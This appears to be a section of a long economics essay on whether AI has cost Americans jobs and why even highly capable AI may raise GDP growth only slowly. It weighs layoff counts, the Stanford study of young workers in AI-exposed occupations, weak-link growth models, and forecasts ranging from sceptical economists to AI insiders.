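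Improvements in quality are harder to measure. Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by a price index, so any error in the index carries over into the growth figure. Suppose spending on software rises from $100 billion to $110 billion. Firms bought 4.8% more software if prices rose by 5%, but 15.8% more if prices fell by 5%. IANS reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of new data on producer prices.

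The problem could be worse with AI, because a subscription can stay at $20 a month for two years while the model behind it becomes far more capable. If statisticians record no change in price when the true price of a given capability has halved, they miss half of what customers are getting. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, so the missing output would be worth about another $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. The real gap is probably smaller, since some customers are abroad and many are businesses that use AI to make other things. Where AI improves those other things, some of the gain appears in GDP anyway.

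GDP can also make an AI boom look better than it is, because it doesn't subtract the wear and ageing of equipment. If chips last five years, a company with $200 billion worth of them has to spend $40 billion a year on replacements. Replacements made in the US count towards GDP in the same way as new capacity, though they leave the company no better equipped than before.

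## Whether AI has cost people their jobs

AI has not caused mass job loss in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which most economists would call close to full employment, so Hanania is right on this point too. Young people may be an exception, because employers have hired fewer of them in the occupations where AI can help with the most tasks. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

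### The national totals

The number of US jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The November drop is well within the survey's margin of error, since a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak month to high interest rates and inflation.

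The unemployment rate is more reassuring, although it is low partly because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. Anyone who lost a job to AI and gave up looking would be among that million. Even if all of them had stayed and were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6%, still far below the 12% in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Many of them probably retired or left the country, so the true effect is smaller.

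Office work has held up, though one would expect AI to do the most damage there. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies in October rose by 108,000 in that sector and by 162,000 in finance and insurance, but the hiring rate did not change. The information sector, where productivity has risen fastest, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October.

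### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) gives the official total for all layoffs and discharges, which includes people fired for poor work.

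| Measure | Jobs per month |
|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, average since May 2023 | About 5,000 |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, October 2026 | About 1,200 |
| Goldman's estimate of AI's net drag on employment in affected industries, June 2026 | About 11,000 |
| All US layoffs and discharges, September 2026 | 1.6 million |

Employers have blamed AI for about one in 320 layoffs. Total layoffs have also fallen from the 1.9 million reported for October 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025).

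Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, can make layoffs sound like progress by saying that AI now does the work. Others cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that companies were spending the money for these roles on AI even where it was not replacing the workers.

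Employers' attributions of job cuts to AI seem unreliable because they vary so much from month to month. By Challenger's count, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not get worse at office work between those months. A few large announcements in May, or a change in what investors wanted to hear, could have caused the drop.

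Goldman's count can also be far too low, because a company can shrink without laying anyone off. If 20 people leave a customer-service department and the firm replaces none of them, 20 jobs disappear without an announcement. In September, 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs. If employers had used AI to avoid replacing 1% of them, 34,000 jobs would have disappeared, nearly seven times the monthly average in Goldman's count.

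Goldman's estimate that AI removes 11,000 jobs a month comes from a model meant to capture more than announced cuts. That is 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of the labour force. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. AI may therefore have created more jobs than it has removed so far, but the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician.

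A survey of workers suggests a much larger number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the survey, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov last summer. About 3% of the 1,250 American workers surveyed said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If the same share of all American workers had lost one, that would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count.

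The true number is probably much closer to Goldman's. Three per cent of the survey's 1,250 respondents is fewer than 40 people, and in any large online survey a few respondents misread the question or click the wrong box. People who lose a job also often don't know the real reason. Even five million would be only about 7% of all layoffs over the period. In the same survey, about 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

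### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most research below the national level relies on AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers measure it by taking a list of each occupation's tasks and rating whether AI could help with each one. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes one widely used set of ratings, by which GPT-4 and the software likely to be built around it could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. A high score does not mean that a job is about to disappear, because an accountant who could work twice as fast with AI can score as high as one whose work AI could do alone.

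The best-known study of workers exposed to AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By September 2025, employment in the exposed group had fallen by 16% relative to the comparison group. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

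A relative decline in employment can be larger than the actual decline. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 110, a 16% relative decline would take the exposed group from 100 to about 92, an actual decline of about 8%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cut all its young staff equally would not create a gap. The result held when they excluded technology firms, and when they excluded occupations that people can do from home. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in hiring would follow the same pattern.

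According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would affect only the young because experienced workers are protected by tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. A new lawyer has mostly textbook knowledge, which a language model can also supply. The same paper describes a separate study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used job advertisements to identify firms that were adopting AI. From 2023, these firms cut their early-career hiring by 22%. This fits the Stanford result, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

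### The newest figures and the critics

In August 2026 the three economists published a revision. In a post summarising it, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap for young workers had widened to 19%. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, gives the comparable figure for July 2025 as 15% and adds that the change came mainly from less hiring. A firm that used to hire five graduates might now hire three, without dismissing anybody.

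The paper's successive headline figures come from different methods, so together they don't show a steady trend. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) records an estimate of 13% in the first version, from August 2025, and the November version had 16%. Both estimates include controls for individual firms, while the rise from 15% to 19% comes from a simpler comparison without them.

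Critics had other explanations from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Slok, the Apollo economist who found no sign of AI in the productivity data, argues that entry-level hiring is weak because employers generally are neither hiring nor firing much, which is hardest on people who don't have a job yet. Brynjolfsson replied that whatever is happening is not going away.

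His reply doesn't settle much, because interest rates also remain a possible explanation. Timing is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few firms could have reorganised around it within months. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the trouble started before the release. An early start means something else was already hurting these occupations, though AI could still be the reason the gap kept growing.

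The August revision partly supports the critics. According to 冷眸, the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. Most importantly, with the improved data, the results that control for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the choice of statistical model. This weakens one of the main defences against the argument about interest rates and overhiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say they are not causal estimates.

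A newer study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no evidence that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. It used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

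Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then also counted as unemployed those who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

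Both studies could be right. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and goes to work in a shop, the number of young programmers falls and unemployment stays the same. The graduate is still worse off, because the shop job probably pays less and doesn't build programming skills. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment among a group as small as recent graduates.

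The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, from Denmark and the US, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But it also cites UK research that found firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

AI is probably part of the reason young people find it harder to get into exposed occupations, but nobody has shown how large a part. Even if AI were the only cause, the effect would be small nationally. If three million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 jobs, or about 0.35% of US employment. That is serious for the people affected, and it appears where one would expect the first signs of job losses from AI, but it isn't mass job loss.

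### Customer service, freelancers and pay

Customer service is an obvious place to look for job losses, since chatbots can answer routine questions. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman sees AI holding down employment there, as well as in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. But customer service shows the split by age too. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses customer service representatives as one of its two examples of exposed occupations in which young workers lost ground while employment of older ones held steady or grew. That pattern fits weak hiring, which would mainly hurt the young, better than a collapse in the need for staff, which should have hurt both groups.

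Freelancers may have felt the effects sooner, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The monthly payroll figures exclude self-employed people, so they would not reflect losses like the writers'.

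Goldman has found that workers who lose their jobs to AI can suffer for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they take about five weeks longer to find work, and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most. This is consistent with the Stanford study, because older workers can be less likely to lose a job but suffer more when they do.

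AI could also reduce workers' incomes without reducing the number of jobs. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and that share began to decline decades before ChatGPT.

Inflation has probably lowered labour's share of income further over the past year. That share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. Rainey puts wage growth over the past year at 3% and inflation at 3.7%, and output per hour rose by about 2%. So workers produced more per hour while their wages bought less. AI need not be the cause, because expensive fuel can raise prices and energy companies' profits before wages catch up.

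The data-centre boom could also be lowering labour's share of gross domestic income, because that income includes the value that chips and other equipment lose as they wear out, which nobody receives as pay. AI would then be reducing labour's share even if it had not replaced any workers.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, pay or employment should be falling behind in the occupations most exposed to it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that wages did grow more slowly in those occupations. But they had also grown more slowly in 2015–2019, before ChatGPT, perhaps because exposed jobs tend to be well paid and the same rise in dollars is a smaller percentage of a high wage. The paper found no significant link between exposure and employment growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite for young workers, whose employment adjusted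 while their pay hardly did. The two studies used different data and age groups, but together they make it hard to blame AI for the fall in labour's share of income.

### Amodei's forecast and McCrory's answer

Amodei made the most famous prediction of mass job loss in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 his head of economics, McCrory, reported no significant effect so far. Lichtenberg took this as an explanation of why Amodei was wrong.

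That verdict is premature. The range runs to May 2030, five years after Amodei's statement, and only its early end has passed. He also said "could", which makes the statement as much a warning as a forecast. Even in 2030 it would be hard to call him wrong, unless he also said how likely he thought the outcome was.

Hanania has since changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and produce about ten times as much. By June he was warning that AI might inherently cause lasting job loss, and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

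McCrory's evidence is about the present. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest level in decades. He also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few.

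This comparison can miss people who have never worked, because government surveys generally assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. In October 2026, 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed were looking for their first job. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, as the Stanford data suggest, some of the people it hurts would be missing from both of McCrory's groups. The comparison is stronger evidence about experienced workers, and it suggests that AI has not pushed many of them out of their jobs.

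McCrory attributes the lack of an effect to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. But people who expect jobs to last until automation is nearly complete would also predict no effect yet. McCrory's forecast, that AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher, runs only to the middle of 2027, so he and Amodei could both turn out to be right.

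Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in about 41 months to reach 10% by May 2030. In today's labour force, that means an extra 250,000 unemployed people every month, about 23 times Goldman's estimate of AI's current drag on jobs. The Stanford gap for young workers is probably the closest available measure of the other half of the forecast, the loss of entry-level white-collar jobs, though it doesn't measure those jobs directly. The gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months, and at that pace it would not reach 50% until 2033. For Amodei's forecast to come true, job losses would therefore have to accelerate sharply, which he expects to happen as AI improves.

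Goldman also expects a large effect, though a smaller one than Amodei does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports the bank's view that many of the layoffs will not come until a recession, because companies have historically made their automation layoffs during downturns. While sales are growing, a manager can avoid unpleasant dismissals by keeping a larger team than necessary. When sales fall, the firm dismisses people anyway, and it may find that it does not need to rehire all of them afterwards. The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so nobody has yet seen what employers with capable AI will do in one.

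## Why capable AI may change growth slowly

AI can become extremely good at some tasks without making the economy grow much faster. The gain depends on how much of the economy's spending goes to those tasks and how much work AI doesn't improve. So Hanania could be right about both capability and growth, even before considering slow diffusion or the uncounted investment behind the J-curve.

### Cost shares

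The simplest way to estimate AI's effect on productivity is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, the percentage gain in total factor productivity is roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the average saving on them. If AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 4% of all costs, productivity rises by about 2%. Spread over five years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the boost ends once firms have made the saving.

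By this rule, a spectacular AI achievement can have a tiny direct effect on GDP. Few people earn a living by proving theorems, so an AI that did all their work for free would hardly change GDP, at least until somebody used the theorems to make something. Software makes up a larger share of the US economy, but still only about 2%.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used the rule that year to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Both inputs have to be small to give a number that low. For example, a 15% saving on tasks that make up 4.4% of costs gives 0.66%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts his estimate at around 0.07 percentage points a year and lists several higher ones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and the top of that range is nearly 19 times Acemoglu's figure.

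The estimates differ so much because economists disagree about which tasks AI can do profitably and how quickly firms will adopt it. Acemoglu thought most tasks exposed to AI were low-value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. He was judging the systems of 2024, and his estimate is probably too low for those of 2026. But even at Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate, US growth would be well below 5%.

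### Weak links

The cost-share rule is an approximation that works best for small changes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that when machines become extremely good at some tasks but people still have to do the rest, the remaining tasks, or weak links, limit how much the economy can produce. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Although a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

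Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to make one unit of its product, and AI makes people ten times as productive in 20 of those hours. The 20 hours shrink to two, so a unit takes 82 hours and the same staff can make 1.22 times as many. If AI did its part instantly, a unit would still take 80 hours, and output would rise only to 1.25 times its old level. In general, if AI multiplies output per hour by A in tasks that take up a share s of the work, then

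total output = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

where output before AI is 1.

If the whole economy worked like this firm, unlimited AI in a fifth of all work would raise GDP by 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling the US rate for the decade before growth returned to its ordinary pace.

The cost-share rule gives the same answer for the tenfold case. A 90% saving on 20% of costs cuts total costs by 18%, and a firm that can make each unit for 82% of the old cost can make 22% more with the same resources. But the affected tasks now take only two of the 82 hours, so another tenfold improvement would raise output by just 2%. As computers got cheaper, each further improvement probably also applied to a smaller part of total costs.

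The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every unit needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, so extra bookkeeping can't make up for a shortage of negotiating.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone.
- AI costs nothing to run.
- AI doesn't improve the remaining tasks, even indirectly through new inventions.
- The economy goes on making the same things.

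The second and third assumptions make the gain look bigger than it would be. The others probably make it look smaller.

The result changes completely as s approaches 1, because there are fewer and fewer weak links to hold output back.

| Share of work AI affects | Output if AI is 10 times as productive | Output if AI is unlimited | Extra yearly growth over ten years with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
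| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 26% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 58% |
| 100% | 10 | No limit | No limit |

With unlimited AI, raising the automated share of work from 20% to 21% adds 1.3% to output, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles output. So an economy could automate much of its work with modest results and then grow explosively when automation is nearly complete. This weakens Hanania's inference, because someone who accepts the weak-link argument should expect fairly ordinary growth in 2026 whether or not an explosion is coming later.

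The argument is older than today's AI systems. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In early 2023 the economist Eli Dourado made a less mathematical version of the argument. He said the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health care were land-use rules, permits and the cost of clinical trials, which better software would not remove. He thought AI would transform media, but media was only about 2% of the world economy. As a teenager he had wrongly predicted that online video would never catch on, but he thought he would have been right to say that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

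### What happens as automation spreads

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more general formula, in which people can make up for a shortage of one task, to some extent, by doing more of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. At zero they can't do it at all, and at 1 or above no task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive in tasks with a share s of GDP, output rises to

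(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its old level. With σ = 1/2 this is 1/(1 − s), which for a fifth of the economy gives 1.25 again. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which gives only 1.10.

They apply the formula to all cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they assume is a third of GDP. Even infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by only about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes this figure from the published version of Jones's article.

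A 19% gain seems too low for the long run, because the formula keeps the number of people and machines in the other tasks fixed. It assumes that accountants whose work disappears do nothing. If everything that AI freed up moved into the remaining two thirds of the economy, those tasks would have 50% more resources, and output would rise to about 1.19 × 1.5, or 1.78 times its old level. Retraining accountants as electricians takes time, so the gain would be closer to 19% at first and might move towards 78% over the years.

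The choice of σ matters even more. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple even if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti have reasons for a low value, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines did a third of the work for free, so it is hard to be confident that 0.3 would still be right.

They also simulate the coming decades with a model in which automation produces new ideas, and these ideas lead to more automation. They run it with two rates of progress:

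| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Little above 2% | Nearly 10% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income shows that the model no longer describes the real economy, but growth would be extraordinary well before that point. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, while US output rose by about 2.3% over the past year, so the economy doesn't seem to be on that path yet.

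Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks were like this, infinitely productive automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 (with σ = 0.3), and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not such tasks exist.

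The historical data behind the model are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation in private business was half what ChatGPT reported, the smallest advantage of machines over people that fits the data falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The model is more useful for showing how weak links delay growth than for predicting when growth will take off.

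Jones thinks growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. He told an audience in February that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which first approached him when the article was already in proof.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

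Moll and Imas reached their guess of 4–5% growth partly by asking what incomes people are likely to have, instead of how fast the economy will grow. At 4.7% a year, an economy doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as big in 15 years and a hundred times as big in 30. They suspect that many people who predict double-digit growth would hesitate to accept the incomes it implies.

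They agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory and show that a standard textbook model can produce it. A firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gets less and less from each new machine, unless machines can do all the work. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $40 of goods a year, and $5 of those machines wears out. If society invests half of what it produces, it adds $20 of machines and loses $5, so the stock of machines grows by 15% a year, and output grows with it. If it invests only a fifth, it adds $8 and loses $5, so growth is 3%. Even complete automation therefore brings explosive growth only if people invest much more than they do now or the machines get much better.

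Moll and Imas say that explosive growth in practice depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things AI automates. If legal documents become nearly free and clients spend the savings on childcare and land, AI's share of the economy shrinks.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
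4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the value it creates.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to consumers instead of production tasks. The third is close to a complaint by the Bennett School of Public Policy, whose article points out that almost all economic studies of AI, including Anthropic's scenarios, focus on how much more people could produce. Few cover what people would want the extra output for.

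Listing five conditions makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But AI that could do every job would make most of the other conditions more likely. If the first had a 60% chance and each of the rest then had a 90% chance, all five would hold 39% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Growth just above 10% also may not need all five. In the machine example, the economy grew by 15% without any technical progress.

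Moll has bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and a second sceptic, Andrew Ho, lose if US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Otherwise they win. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes rebounds from recessions. The sceptics staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, so they should expect to profit if they think the chance of such growth is below 20%.

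The bet tests a narrower claim than the one in the article. If growth reached 12% in 2032, Moll would win, even though he and Imas would have been wrong to call growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

### The case for faster growth

Most serious replies accept the weak-link arithmetic but dispute its inputs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible, but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right about when AI will surpass experts at virtually all tasks, weak links in office work could disappear within a few years. Automating physical work would still require building robots.

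Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti leave out an expected market response, which is that inventors work on bottlenecks because they can make the most money there. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks according to the same general pattern. If AI could design a house in a minute but laying bricks was still slow, investors would pour money into bricklaying robots.

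This is probably the best reply to the weak-link argument, because it gives a reason why s should rise faster as AI improves. It works better for weak links that investors can pay to improve, such as robots, than for others. Investors can't easily change planning law, and parents will care whether a person looks after their baby no matter what is invented.

Coey also suggests adding to the model "digital workers", whose numbers would grow with investment instead of with the human population. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) develop this idea further in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Doubling an economy's workers and machines more than doubles its output, because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For much of history, greater output fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. AI could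 restore it, since a company can add AI workers just by buying more chips.

However, a digital worker removes a bottleneck only if it can do the task people are still doing. A million AI programmers would not relieve a hospital's shortage of nurses. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them, but other economists have built models in which AI spreads widely. Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature and concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital copy and improve itself, and that each would speed up growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's own model produced surges in growth more easily than expected.

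The other main argument for taking very fast growth seriously is historical. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu said that economic growth had already accelerated by about this much after the invention of farming and again in the Industrial Revolution. In the UK, GDP per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast.

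In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) thinks this comparison is misleading. Incomes in early modern Britain varied widely from year to year, so people had often lived through single years with ten times the average growth. Such years are rare today. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against yearly variation, and finds that an equally surprising change today would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8%.

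That is a good answer to the argument that the Industrial Revolution would have seemed just as incredible in advance. It is less useful as a forecast, because the size of yearly swings in an economy that depended on harvests is weak evidence of what machines that can do office work will be able to produce.

### What forecasters expect

According to Asterisk, nearly all the economists in Tom Cunningham's collection of forecasts for 2025–2035 expect growth below 3% a year, while the AI insiders all expect much more, up to about 30%. Some economists are more pessimistic than Moll and Imas. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks the US would be lucky to repeat even the brief period around the turn of the century when labour productivity grew by about 3% a year.

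The best survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, because it separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. It covered the general public and four groups of experts. The economists among them had published on AI, spoken at major AI conferences or worked in one of the top 100 economics departments.

Besides the overall forecasts, with their median of 2.5% growth, the survey asked for predictions under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

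- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%.

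Even with rapid AI progress, the experts expected growth of only around 4% a year, and the economists expected 3.5%. But they expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million jobs.

The weak-link formula gives a rough way to compare these forecasts. Suppose the US would grow by 2% a year without AI, and displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks. The table shows how much of the economy's work AI would have to be doing for free after ten years to produce each growth rate.

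| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Share of work AI would have to do for free |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the survey | 2.5% | 5% |
| Experts in the survey, under rapid progress | About 4% | 18% |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 18–25% |
| Anthropic's "substantial" scenario | 5.4% | 28% |
| Low end of Amodei's range | 10% | 53% |
| Anthropic's "extreme" scenario | 15.4% | 71% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 91% |

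By this measure, Amodei's forecast requires AI to take over about half of all work, not all of it, within a decade and at almost no cost, while the people it displaces quickly find other useful work. That would be extremely fast, but weak links alone don't rule it out.

The experts' 4% looks low in comparison. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most tasks better than people by 2030, yet the experts forecast growth that would require AI to take over only about a fifth of the work in ten years. They had been told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. They must have expected a long delay or very persistent weak links.

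Company managers might know better than either camp what their own firms will do. Princeton BCF (2026) describes a study in which Nick Bloom and colleagues used central bank surveys to question 6,000 executives. About 70% of their firms used AI. The executives reported that it had barely affected employment or productivity over the previous three years, but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, doubling would raise that to 3%, which is much more than Acemoglu predicts but far short of explosive growth. However, the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so they may have had little experience on which to base their forecasts.

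### Why the two camps do not converge

Years of argument have done little to bring the two sides together. Asterisk describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5%, and the median AI expert said 25%. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win prizes for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, and the experts' was still 25%.

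The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, they each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

The Asterisk essay, whose author is on the sceptical side, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Its first example is Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces infinite growth under some assumptions and growth as usual under others, so it gives people who already find one set of assumptions more plausible little reason to change their minds.

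Bayes' rule shows how this can happen among reasonable people. Suppose both groups hear an argument they consider twice as likely to exist if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% should move to about 10%, and someone who started at 25% should move to 40%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely instead of twice, they would end up at 84% and 97%, which is close enough that they could start discussing what to do.

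Cunningham instead thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. If so, the progress of the past two years should have brought them closer. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and they disagreed more within each group than between groups. So even a new model that breaks every record may lead few economists to expect faster growth, and Hanania's combination of beliefs could remain common for some time.

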